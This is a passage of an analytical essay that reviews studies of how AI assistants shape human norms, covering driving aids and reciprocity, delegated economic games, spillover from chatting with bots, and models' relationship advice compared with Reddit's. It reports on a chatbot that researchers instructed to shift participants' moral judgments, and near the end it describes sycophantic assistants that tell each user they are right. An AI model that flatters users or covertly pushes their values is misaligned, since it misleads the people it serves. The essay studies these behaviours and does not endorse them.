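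The survey measured participants' attitudes but didn't ask them to guess what most people think, which would have revealed something about their expectations. That omission doesn't matter for some purposes, such as studying effects on elections, which count private opinions one by one. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to change the outcome of an election. Norms follow private opinions less directly, as the imagined town's first summer illustrates.

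### Cars that steer for their drivers

Some defaults are actions rather than words. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied a very simple kind of default, automatic driving aids, with 150 pairs of people. Participants at home steered small robot cars over the internet, watching through onboard cameras. In each of ten rounds, the two cars in a pair approached each other on a single-lane road. Each driver could earn up to $1.50 a round for reaching the far end, with less for slower trips and nothing after 30 seconds. A car that left the road to let the other pass lost three-quarters of its speed.

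This is the game of chicken. If *b* is the value of driving straight through and *c* is the loss from swerving, the driver choosing a row receives these payoffs.

| | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| I go straight | 0 | b |
| I swerve | b − c | b − c |

Two drivers who take turns giving way each average b − c/2 a round, more than the b − c they would get if both always swerved. But to start taking turns, one of them has to give way with no assurance that the other will do so next time.

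The researchers gave some pairs automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it came near an obstacle and left the next move to the driver. Other pairs had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment if the driver had not. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the share of rounds that were part of a turn-taking sequence, with 15 pairs in each cell.

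| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both devices | 5.3% | 5.3% |

When drivers couldn't send messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which one driver gave way to the other from 34.6 percent to 48.6 percent. With automatic steering, the share fell to 4.7 percent. In nearly every round, drivers with automatic steering were still heading straight at each other when the warning came. They also drove faster, sent fewer messages, and often passed each other before a message could arrive.

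The payoffs account for much of this. With automatic steering, two drivers who both go straight no longer crash. Each pays only the cost of the automatic swerve, *c\**, and receives b − c\* instead of 0. If c\* is no larger than c, going straight is never worse than swerving, whatever the other driver does. Drivers with automatic steering earned more than any other group, including pairs in other groups that managed to take turns. When drivers could send messages, those with automatic steering made about 65 cents a round, compared with 56 cents for manual drivers.

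One could therefore argue that nothing of value was lost. If social norms serve people whose interests conflict, as Bicchieri holds, then people no longer need the norm once a device removes the conflict. The participants did seem to value considerate treatment for its own sake, since they were more satisfied with partners who had given way, regardless of their own earnings. That is a reason to miss the custom, but it doesn't show that the device made anyone less willing to reciprocate.

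Other results are harder to explain by payoffs alone. When cars had both devices, they first stopped and then swerved slowly, so an automatic swerve left a driver with a lower payoff than a deliberate one. Taking turns was again the most profitable arrangement. Yet pairs who could send messages took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds, compared with 24.7 percent of rounds for manual drivers.

The researchers also tested whether the effect would outlast the device. They used 60 of the 300 participants, and all 60 could send messages. Fifteen pairs drove manually for five rounds and then received automatic steering, and their behavior changed quickly. Another 15 pairs started with automatic steering and lost it after five rounds. The researchers told these drivers about the change, but they did not give way noticeably more often than would be expected if the device were still on.

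Shirado and colleagues interpret this as a lasting social effect, but the evidence for that is weak. They detected no recovery among 15 pairs over five rounds of at most 30 seconds each, and a larger or longer experiment might have found one. The lack of recovery might also have a simple explanation, since a driver whose partner has driven straight at her five times has some grounds for expecting a sixth. Her empirical expectations would have changed, but only about that partner. Pairing the drivers with new partners would help show whether they had learned something about their original partner or acquired a habit of their own.

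Two years later, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) reported a follow-up in *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, with 240 people in 120 pairs. Some drove robot cars and others drove virtual ones. Without automatic steering, the rate of turn-taking with robot cars was 4.7 percent when drivers could not exchange messages and 24.7 percent when they could. With virtual cars, the rates were 15.3 and 17.3 percent. With automatic steering, no pair took turns, whichever kind of car they drove and whether or not they could exchange messages. The finding therefore doesn't depend on whether people believe they are handling real objects. The experiment did not test what happens after automatic steering is switched off.

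The researchers describe turn-taking as a norm of reciprocity, which is plausible because drivers often yield to each other by tacit agreement. But in both experiments, the researchers inferred the norm from the drivers' behavior and did not ask the drivers what they expected of their partners or what they thought their partners expected of them.

The steering device is much simpler than an AI assistant, but its contrast with the braking device may also apply to assistants. Suppose two colleagues regularly want the same meeting room at the same hour. An assistant that works like automatic braking would point out the clash and leave them to sort it out, and over a few months they might come to alternate. An assistant that works like automatic steering would move one of the meetings before either colleague knew about the clash, so neither would have the chance to do the other a favor. Shirado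 and colleagues make a similar distinction between machines that support human decisions and machines that replace them. This distinction could also help explain why Yasseri and colleagues, reviewing the wider literature, find that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation.

### When a model divides the money

Other people may also judge an assistant that acts for its user. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used Krupka and Weber's method to find out what people consider appropriate when a language model plays an economic game on someone's behalf. Earlier experiments had found that people behave differently toward machines than toward people. For example, they demand more money before accepting an offer from a language model. Niszczota and Antoniou wanted to know whether different norms might explain this.

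In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in the dictator game. They could earn a bonus for matching the most common rating. Half rated decisions made by a person, and half rated decisions made by a language model to which a person had delegated the task.

Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate, but most divisions were rated lower when the model had made them. On the scale from −1 to 1, the difference was 0.21 when the recipient got £4 and 0.20 for the equal split. One step on the scale is two-thirds of a point, so a difference of 0.20 is what would result if three in ten raters had chosen one step lower. The ratings did not differ reliably for the most generous divisions, which gave the recipient £8 or more.

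The drop was larger on average for divisions that favored the person who had delegated, which suggests that people suspect others of using a machine to exploit them. That suspicion can't explain the lower rating for the equal split, which exploits nobody. Perhaps some raters think people should decide for themselves how to share money with someone, even if a model would arrive at the same amount.

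The second experiment, with 1,505 people in the United States, concerned the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. Rejecting a low offer is a way to enforce fairness at one's own expense. Niszczota and Antoniou predicted that people would find it less appropriate for a language model to do this than for a person, but they found no significant difference. They had planned the sample to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller one, but they found no sign that people object to a machine enforcing a norm on someone's behalf.

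Participants considered rejection somewhat more appropriate overall when the model made an offer to a person than when a person made the offer. Surprisingly, the difference came from offers that gave the responder more than half. For stingy offers, the proposer's identity made no clear difference. This may be because turning down a generous offer from a person seems rude, and people feel less obliged to be polite to a machine.

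Unlike the autocomplete and driving experiments, these experiments measured a norm, but only at a single moment, so they cannot show whether delegation is changing how people think they should treat each other. They do suggest that if a model kept most of the money for its user, people would still judge the offer against an equal split, and more harshly than if a person had made it. This is some evidence against one version of the worry about defaults.

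Delegation could also weaken a norm less directly, by helping people avoid blame. Niszczota and Antoniou mention earlier work suggesting that people use machines to deflect blame for an unfavorable offer. Someone who would be ashamed to offer £2 out of £10 might let a model decide, expecting it to offer about that much without being told to. A user could cheat in a similar way by asking an assistant only for a good result and not asking how it got it. The ratings suggest that other people would not accept this excuse, but participants in the experiment knew that a model had made the offer. A recipient who gets £2 and a polite note, and doesn't know a machine was involved, might conclude that people now divide money this way.

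## Repeated interaction and habits carried over to people

The second premise is that contact with assistants changes people themselves, not just the messages assistants help them write, and that the change lasts and affects how people deal with one another. Spillover here means carrying habits formed with an assistant over into dealings with people. For example, a man might spend his mornings typing orders such as "shorter" and "no, again" to an assistant that answers pleasantly every time. Spillover would occur if this made him curt with his colleagues in the afternoon.

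### How a habit could carry over

In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues called the carryover of habits from AI to people "norm leakage" and proposed a mechanism for it. A user discovers that terse commands work as well as courteous requests. He faces no penalty for using them, since an assistant doesn't take offense or complain about him to others. Terse commands also save effort, so he keeps using them and the habit strengthens. A similar enough situation with a person then triggers the habit. Gu and colleagues expect sycophancy to speed this up, because an assistant that always agrees gives its user little practice in justifying himself or making amends.

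The idea that habits formed with AI assistants could carry over to people draws on research on other behavior. People who recycle at work, for instance, are more likely to recycle at home. Psychologists explain such transfers partly by a wish to be consistent and partly by self-perception, in which people infer their attitudes from their own behavior. Transfer is more likely between situations that seem alike, so bad habits formed with an assistant would probably affect instant messages to colleagues before conversation at dinner, because people may write to the assistant and to colleagues in nearly identical windows on the same screen.

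Spillover differs from persuasion, in which what an assistant says changes a user's opinion. An assistant could recommend apologizing after every quarrel, and its users could still lose the habit because they never have to apologize to it.

For more than thirty years, researchers have argued that "computers are social actors", meaning that people bring human manners such as politeness and turn-taking to their dealings with machines. Spillover would carry manners in the other direction, from machines back to people. The two ideas are only partly compatible. If people treated assistants exactly as they treat each other, they would have no bad habits to bring back, and if they treated assistants like household appliances, they would be unlikely to carry those habits over to colleagues. Spillover needs something in between, and there is some evidence that people do see talking machines that way.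 *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (Lima and Morisseau, 2025) discusses a study of conversations with an older chatbot, Jabberwacky, in which De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that people treat such programs as neither quite objects nor quite human.

### Straight after dealing with a machine

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) describes the brief experiment that comes closest to testing this mechanism. Participants spent two and a half minutes in a text chat with a partner, thinking up a funny caption for a photo. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. In fact everyone was chatting with GPT-4, whose instructions differed slightly so that Alex would sound human. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by another participant called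 Taylor, on a scale from 1 to 10.

Across two experiments with 1,261 people in total, those who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings than the other group did. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.24 when participants expected Taylor to see the rating and 0.21 when only the researchers would see it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 means a random member of the AI group would rate the caption lower than a random member of the other group about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

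Tey and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations. A separate sample of 946 people found the captions from the two groups equally funny, so the AI group's behavior was not just a result of getting used to better jokes. The AI group was also no more likely to suspect that Taylor was a bot. In the transcripts, participants were more demanding and less warm toward the AI and left more of the work to it, but they were no less polite. This is some evidence against Gu and colleagues' prediction that users will drop politeness once it brings no advantage.

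Both groups had the same obliging partner, so the partner's obligingness can't explain why they behaved differently. The difference must have come from what participants believed about the partner. The experiment also had no group that skipped the chat, so talking to an AI may have made people harsher, or talking to Alex may have made them kinder. If Alex made them kinder, an assistant would do harm only when it replaced a person, not when someone would otherwise have worked alone.

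The design also can't detect a habit that builds up over months. Tey and colleagues included only people who had used AI more than once or twice, and any habits those people had already formed would be equally common in both groups. The experiment isolates the effect of how a single conversation was labeled.

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, separated the effect of labeling a partner as a robot or a human from the effect of the partner's behavior. In two experiments, 4,171 people in the United States played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner they believed was either a robot or another participant, but which was always a simple program. Some programs always cooperated, some always defected, some chose at random, and some played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's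 last move. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a new partner, who was a real person except in the few cases when nobody was available.

In the first experiment, participants who had played with a supposed robot cooperated less with the new partner, but they were also more likely to suspect that this partner wasn't real. Harrell and Traeger had also paired people from the same condition, so two people who had both played with a defecting program might have made each other less cooperative. In the second experiment, they paired people regardless of condition. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the effect of the robot label shrank but remained.

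The table below converts odds ratios from the second experiment into chances of cooperating at the start of play with the new partner. The conversion requires a baseline, so the table uses an assumed 50% chance for players who had faced a supposed human who chose at random.

| What the first partner did | Player thought it was human | Player thought it was a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose at random | 50% | 43% |
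| Always cooperated | 62% | 54% |
| Played tit for tat | 66% | 59% |
| Always defected | 51% | 44% |

People who had played with a defecting partner started out cooperating about as much as those whose partner had chosen at random, but they cooperated less as the game went on, and the gap was clear by the fourth round. Those who had played with a cooperative partner cooperated more at first, but this effect was gone by the third or fifth round, depending on the partner's strategy. A robot partner's behavior carried over about as strongly as that of a partner people believed was human.

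The label seems to reduce cooperation partly by reducing empathy. Before play began, participants reported less sympathy for a robot partner and less effort to see things from its side, and this accounted for part of the later drop in cooperation with people. However, the robots in this study were pictures on a screen that could only choose between two buttons. Harrell and Traeger point out that talking tends to promote cooperation, so an assistant that talks might have a different effect.

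How an AI treats people could also affect their willingness to enforce norms on each other. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments in which 2,425 people received an unfair share of something from either an AI or a person and could then punish another person for behaving badly. Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2024) found that those treated unfairly by an AI were less likely to punish. They suggest that people blame an AI less for unfairness, which leaves them with less desire to act against the next injustice. The effect appeared even when the two injustices occurred in different contexts.

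Of all the results on spillover, this one bears most directly on norms, since a norm loses force when nobody bothers to object to violations. It is compatible with Niszczota and Antoniou's finding that people judge a stingy split more harshly when a language model makes it, because people can think a split inappropriate without blaming the machine for it. Harrell and Traeger observe that nobody in the experiments dealt with a fair AI, so it is unclear how much of the indifference came from the unfairness and how much from dealing with a machine. The difference could also come partly from the other group, if being cheated by a person left them angry and unusually eager to punish the next offender.

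Kim and McGill studied how machines that seem emotionally capable affect people. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who interacted with such robots or virtual assistants saw them as more human, and could then come to see actual people as less human. Gu and colleagues add that this made people more tolerant of the mistreatment of others. If so, giving an assistant a warm manner does not protect against this effect, because the machine's apparent emotional ability caused it in these experiments.

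Gu and colleagues treat all four sets of experiments as support for norm leakage, which they define as the carryover of communicative habits. This stretches the definition, because Harrell and Traeger's participants exchanged no words with their robots, and Zhang and colleagues explain their results by blame rather than habit. The experiments do make it plausible that dealing with a machine can affect how people treat the next person they meet. They give much less support to the specific claim about terse commands, which predicts an effect that grows with practice.

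### After five days, and after two weeks

Researchers have to follow people for longer to find out whether such changes last. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. For one group, the chatbot had no information from previous days. For another, it received summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, it had a profile based on a questionnaire that the participant had filled in beforehand.

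By the end, participants found it more acceptable for people to turn to chatbots. Average agreement rose by 0.17 points for seeking advice, 0.45 for seeking care, 0.47 for seeking friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information. These answers reflect participants' own beliefs about what is acceptable, not their expectations about others. They also concern how people deal with machines, so they do not yet show any change in how people treat each other.

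The trial came closer to that by asking participants how comfortable they felt seeking advice. In two of the three groups, participants ended up less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts than at the start. In the third group, whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. After the trial, participants felt most comfortable asking the chatbot.

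The decline could matter for norms, because if people stop taking their quarrels to friends, the friends lose a chance to say that an apology is due. But the decline is hard to interpret because everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot. Five days of thinking about draining relationships might make anybody warier of confiding in a friend. The comparison between groups is sounder because Akbulut and colleagues assigned people to them at random. Participants whose chatbot had the profile ended up 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than those whose chatbot remembered nothing. The difference for friends was 0.25 points and narrowly missed statistical significance.

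Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot with a dossier seems like a machine and so does not replace a friend, whereas one that recalls yesterday's conversation seems more like a person. This would explain the decline in the group whose chatbot had a memory, but not the decline in the group whose chatbot forgot everything overnight.

Gu and colleagues mention a longer, four-week trial in which people who used AI more also reported socializing less with real people. This trial also had no group without AI. People who were already withdrawing from others may simply have used the chatbot more.

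*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of a single session. In the study, 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each case, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, about the wrong itself for four of the cases and about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, for the other four. They then rated the case again, and 47 of them did so once more about two weeks later.

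| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The researchers instructed the chatbot to change participants' moral values, by arguing a participant's first rating down if it was above 5 and up if it was below 5. The study is therefore about persuasion rather than spillover, though its title could give the impression that merely talking to a chatbot changes moral values. It also compares arguments with small talk, so it can't show that a chatbot persuades more durably than a person making the same points would.

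The chatbot argued high ratings down and low ratings up, which also creates a statistical problem. Someone who rates a case 8 partly by chance will tend to give a lower rating next time, even if nobody argues with her, so this regression to the mean would look like persuasion. The neutral conversations are a poor check on it because their cases included both high and low ratings, whose drifts would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that exclude regression to the mean, but choosing the direction at random would have been simpler.

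Teng and colleagues also write that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, although the later ratings did not differ significantly from those given straight after the conversation. Effects on how much punishment participants thought the wrongdoer deserved were small and inconsistent. Participants found the arguing chatbot no more convincing than the one that made small talk, which the researchers take as a sign that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them.

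If the result holds up in a larger sample, five minutes of argument can change a personal normative belief for at least two weeks. That supports the second premise's claim about durability. The spillover experiments support its claim about how people treat one another, but they tested people only minutes later. None of these studies shows that dealing with an assistant that isn't trying to persuade users causes a lasting change in how they treat others.

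### Do people keep the two apart?

People adapt their manners to their company. A woman who swears with her friends doesn't usually swear at her grandmother, and practice with her friends doesn't make her more likely to. She may learn just as easily that curt requests are fine for an assistant but rude to a colleague, particularly if her colleagues tell her so. On this view, repeated interaction with an assistant could even make her curtness less likely to carry over to people, by giving her more experience of the difference.

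Lima and Morisseau see little evidence that people who abuse voice assistants go on to treat people the same way. They compare the worry to the fear that violent video games make players violent, which researchers have since largely reassessed. In the Jabberwacky study, users insulted the chatbot far more than people insult each other, but seemed aware that their words were harmless. Another study Lima and Morisseau cite found that people who were abusive toward robots were also more abusive in their tweets. Its researchers attributed this to antisocial personalities, which would produce the correlation even if interacting with robots didn't change anyone's behavior.

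Their argument is weaker when the two settings look alike, and they acknowledge that people now often talk to each other through interfaces much like those they use for assistants. The argument also assumes that users are aware of how they are behaving. A user would notice herself insulting a colleague, but the participants who marked down Taylor's caption may not have noticed they were being harsh. Children who use assistants while still learning manners may not have separate manners for assistants and people, which is why Gu and colleagues call for research on children in particular.

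Some people who have close relationships with chatbots feel obliged to treat their companion with respect, depending on how much agency they think it has. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) report this in *Large Language Lovers*, which draws on about 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. They describe the norms of these relationships as distinct from those between humans. These users aren't typical, but they show that courtesy toward a machine can persist when nothing enforces it.

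The effects are also small. Gu and colleagues reply that a modest effect could matter because assistants now handle so many conversations, including some that people would once have had with each other. The strength of this argument depends on how long the effect lasts. If it wears off within minutes, even a billion users would have only brief lapses, and their habits would not change. Some people would still encounter these lapses more than others, such as customer service workers who take over from a chatbot, because every customer they meet has just dealt with a machine.

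Another difficulty in identifying spillover outside the laboratory is that messages between people may become more curt for reasons unrelated to assistants. Gu and colleagues note that messaging platforms already favored brevity and directness. The experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random, but they cover minutes or days. A comparison of whole offices over several years would need a record of how people there wrote to each other before they had assistants.

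### Could patience carry over too?

If bad habits can carry over, good ones presumably can too. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may practice patience or empathy with an AI, and that some assistants already model politeness. Someone who rehearses a difficult apology with an assistant might well make a better one. The evidence for beneficial spillover is about as good as the evidence for harmful spillover, since it comes from the same experiments. In Harrell and Traeger's second study, people who had played tit for tat with a robot were more likely to start by cooperating with a stranger than people who had played a supposed human choosing at random. Playing with a cooperative human partner had an even larger positive effect.

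An assistant can be patient with its users without giving them any practice in patience. They can interrupt it, repeat themselves and change their minds, and it will wait. They don't need to be patient in return, except perhaps when it keeps misunderstanding them. They would have to learn patience by imitating the assistant, and people may not take a machine's patience as an example, since waiting seems to take it no effort.

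Harrell and Traeger's studies of robot partners hint at the same problem. When a partner always cooperated, participants took advantage of it more readily if they thought it was a robot. A partner playing tit for tat answered each defection with a defection. In both studies, the estimated benefit for the next human partner was larger after tit for tat than after unconditional cooperation, although the researchers compared each strategy with random play, not directly with the other. An assistant that pushes back when its user is rude might therefore teach the user more about getting along with people than one that never objects.

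## Homogenized advice

According to the third premise, the lasting changes that assistants cause in their users mostly don't cancel out, because assistants lean the same way for most of the people who consult them. If the changes did cancel out, a norm might stay where it was. Suppose one resident of a town becomes readier to apologize after months of talking to an assistant, and her neighbor becomes less ready. People in the town would then apologize about as often as before.

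Advice is homogenized when it varies less across users than the advice they would otherwise have gotten from different people. If everyone in a town already followed the same newspaper column on manners, replacing the column with an AI assistant would not homogenize the advice they get.

An assistant's advice to different people can be similar in its verdict, its reasoning or its tone. If three people quarrel with colleagues for different reasons and ask the same assistant what to do, it gives the same verdict if it tells them all to apologize. It might tell only one to apologize but reason the same way each time, by considering how everyone feels and never what colleagues owe each other. Or the replies might share only a tone, with the assistant thanking each person for being open and calling the hurt understandable.

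When an assistant gives many people the same verdict, such as that they should apologize, it affects norms most directly, because the people who follow the advice act alike. Shared reasoning is harder to detect because the answers still differ from case to case, but people may also stop considering things the assistant always leaves out. A shared tone may mostly affect how people write rather than whether they apologize.

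### How much of a lean survives averaging

Suppose researchers measure an adviser's lean, its gap from the community's own answer, in points on a scale from "never apologize" to "always apologize". An adviser leans one way on some questions and the other way on others, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Let ρ be the correlation between the leans of any two advisers, so that ρ is 0 if they lean independently and 1 if they always lean alike. If *n* advisers serve equal numbers of people, the variance of the average lean is

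σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

The formula comes from the variance of the sum of the *n* leans, which has *n* terms of σ², one for each adviser, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of advisers. Dividing this by *n*² gives the variance of the average. The table applies the formula to 1,000 advisers whose leans each have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Correlation between advisers | Standard deviation of the average lean | Number of independent advisers with the same effect |
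|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 points | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 points | 5 |
| 0.6 | 7.7 points | 1.7 |
| 1 (a single shared model) | 10 points | 1 |

Averaging removes almost all of the individual leans when advisers are independent, but leaves more than three-quarters when their correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, a million advisers would do almost no better than a thousand, because the standard deviation of the average can't fall below σ√ρ. The formula also leaves out any constant lean that all advisers share. If they are all 5 points too lenient on every question, the average is too, whatever the correlation.

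A forecasting study gives a rough idea of how large the correlation might be. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three companies, to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The formula gives an average lean of 8.8 points for a correlation of 0.77 and 3.2 to 5.5 points for the human range. By these figures, replacing people with models would make the average lean about two or three times as large, much less than the thirtyfold difference between the first and last rows of the table.

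Spiro's figure probably exaggerates how similar the models' biases are. His study measures error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Two strangers who answered "about 50 percent" to every question would be wrong by about the same amount in the same direction each time, so their errors would correlate almost perfectly even if they shared no bias.

Advice also differs from forecasting in how error is measured. Forecasts are judged against events, so a whole community can be wrong together. A lean in advice is a departure from the community's own answer, so the community's advice has no lean on average. If a woman's friends share the local prejudice about apologies, for example, their advice has no lean in this sense. Advisers who are a fair sample of the community may therefore come close to the independent case after all. The sample would not be fair if people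 took their quarrels only to friends they could rely on to take their side.

Spiro also tested whether people had absorbed the models' biases. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT appeared, the forecasts of a skilled online community moved toward the models' answers, but no more than new information about the outcomes would explain. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. Skilled forecasters are also among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot, so the result is weak evidence about people who ask for personal advice, such as whether to apologize to a sister.

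### Advice about leaving a partner

In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Van Nuenen (2026) compared models' advice on questions of conduct with advice from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where strangers advise each other and vote on the replies. He gave the text of 11,565 posts, without any instructions, to four inexpensive models from different companies, and compared each reply with the post's highest-voted comment of reasonable length.

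His main measure was a "leave ratio", the number of expressions such as "break up" and "walk away" divided by the total number of these and expressions such as "communicate", "forgive" and "work on". He also singled out 153 posts on which the community largely agreed, meaning that at least 70 percent of substantial comments used the language of leaving. These posts mostly described abuse, infidelity or threats to someone's safety.

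| Source of the advice | Leave ratio, all posts | Leave ratio, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-voted comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the high-consensus posts, the models averaged 0.46, so by this measure they recommended leaving about half as often as people did. One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticized her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behavior and told her to start making an exit plan. GPT-4.1-nano suggested an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counseling.

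Counting words is a crude way to measure advice, since "don't leave" contains "leave". As a check, Van Nuenen had two people compare 50 pairs of replies. Both saw a clear difference in 20 pairs, and in all 20 they agreed on which reply more strongly favored leaving. He acknowledges that larger models might behave differently from the cheap ones he tested.

Van Nuenen calls the pattern "recognition without authorization", meaning that the models identify harm but hold back from telling the user to act on it. The models used terms such as "red flag" and "gaslighting" about as often as the commenters did. For the 891 posts where all four models identified some kind of harm, their average leave ratio was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the community.

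He also claims that the models apply a fixed ceiling however clear the situation is, but this has less support. He points out that the gap between people and models grows as the community agrees more. But every model's ratio rose substantially on the high-consensus posts, and the models' average was about half the human figure both on those posts and on all posts. The models seem to respond to how serious a situation is, but more cautiously than people do. Selecting posts because commenters wrote about leaving also guarantees a high human figure.

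The four models were most alike in tone. The top comments averaged 0.13 on a sentiment scale, while the models all scored between 0.63 and 0.97. The models also used therapy vocabulary two to five times as often as the commenters did, and spread it more evenly across topics. When a post asked how to split the rent with a higher-earning partner, the top comment proposed dividing it in proportion to income, while a model wrote about honoring one's boundaries around financial security.

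The models were less alike in how they understood the problems. When van Nuenen had them sort the posts into 70 categories, they all agreed on only 17.8 percent of the posts. Their verdicts differed from the community's in the same direction, but by different amounts. DeepSeek ended one reply about a demanding boyfriend with the word "RUN", and GPT-4.1-nano raised the possibility of "reconsidering the relationship altogether".

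This is good evidence that models from different companies can lean the same way relative to a particular community. It is weaker evidence of homogenized advice, because van Nuenen compared the models with one comment per post and did not measure how much the comments in a thread differed. A person who posts on the forum can read all the replies. Even in a high-consensus thread, up to 30 percent of them may not mention leaving, and she can get some idea of what other people would think of her from their number and votes. A user who asks an assistant once gets a single answer and no vote count.

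### Is the community the better standard?

The models' caution may be reasonable, even where they advised conversation and hundreds of strangers urged the poster to leave. The strangers heard only one side. They cannot find out what the poster left out, whether she has money or anywhere to go, or how things went after she took their advice. Van Nuenen adds that voters on this forum reward certainty and bluntness, so its advice is probably more extreme than what most people would hear from friends. He uses the forum as a baseline for measuring differences and does not claim that its advice is right.

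The community's agreement may also come partly from familiarity. Controlling behavior accounts for 28 percent of the high-consensus posts but only 8 percent of all posts, while family conflicts and cultural differences rarely produce a consensus. Regular readers have seen hundreds of stories about controlling partners and know how commenters usually respond. They may have learned to recognize a dangerous pattern early, or they may assume that new stories match the ones they have already read.

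The forum's advice is easiest to defend when one partner controls the other. The controlled partner has usually heard advice like the models' already, and people around her may have told her for years that he means well and that she should try to understand him. Ministral used phrases such as "understand his perspective" 32 times as often as the commenters did, and GPT-4.1-nano used them 10 times as often. Such advice is sensible for an ordinary quarrel, but it could help keep her in the relationship. For a couple who argued about the dishes, the forum's readiness to recommend a breakup could do more damage than the models' advice.

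So neither source is the better standard for every post, and choosing between them would require knowing what happened to the people who followed each kind of advice. The third premise does not depend on which advice is better. If most residents of a town would have told the woman to leave her husband, and her assistant tells her to talk to him, the assistant's advice leans away from the town's norms even if it is wiser. Few users live among people who share the norms of r/relationship_advice, so the gap on Reddit doesn't measure how far models lean from their users' own communities.

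### The values behind a choice

In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for common reasons behind different pieces of advice. They took 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit forums: one for questions to men, one for questions to women, one on careers and one on friendship. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. They used GPT-4o to name the main value behind each option, in this case fulfillment and stability. They then grouped the 2,288 values under four headings: Exploration & Growth, Achievement & Impact, Security & Stability, and Benevolence & Connection.

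GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash each had to choose one option in every dilemma, without giving reasons. For any two values *i* and *j*, Chen and colleagues calculated a winning rate,

Rᵢⱼ = (times the model preferred i to j) / (dilemmas in which i and j competed),

and averaged each value's three rates to get an overall score. A score above 0.5 means that the value usually prevailed. In all three models, Benevolence & Connection scored lowest, and Exploration & Growth scored significantly higher than both it and Security & Stability. The preference for growth over connection appeared on every forum, although for DeepSeek it was not statistically significant on the forum for questions to men. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of the choices unchanged.

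This does not necessarily conflict with van Nuenen's finding that models were slower than people to recommend leaving a partner, though models that put growth before connection would presumably be quick to do so. Chen and colleagues compared values with each other and did not ask what people would have chosen in the same dilemmas. People who post about a move to the city may mostly want to go, and may describe it so attractively that almost any reader would encourage them. A human panel might then have favored growth as much as the models did, or even more.

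The study therefore shows that three models have similar preferences, but not that these preferences are a lean. Similar scores also don't mean that the models chose the same option in each dilemma. The format may also affect the results, since a model that has to pick one option can't recommend a conversation first, as van Nuenen's models often did. Chen and colleagues assume that a single value motivates each option, but someone may move to a city both to grow and to be near a friend.

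If people do weigh connection more heavily than the models do, the pattern would be a good example of shared reasoning. The models' advice varied with the setting, favoring security more often and growth less often on the forum for questions to women than on the careers forum. Two users could therefore receive quite different recommendations without noticing that both gave less weight to care and loyalty.

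### When everyone is told they are right

Sycophancy complicates the third premise, because a sycophantic assistant gives different users different verdicts. Suppose Anna and Ben quarrel at work, and an impartial colleague would divide the blame equally. Each describes the quarrel to a sycophantic assistant, which assigns its user 20 percent of the blame.

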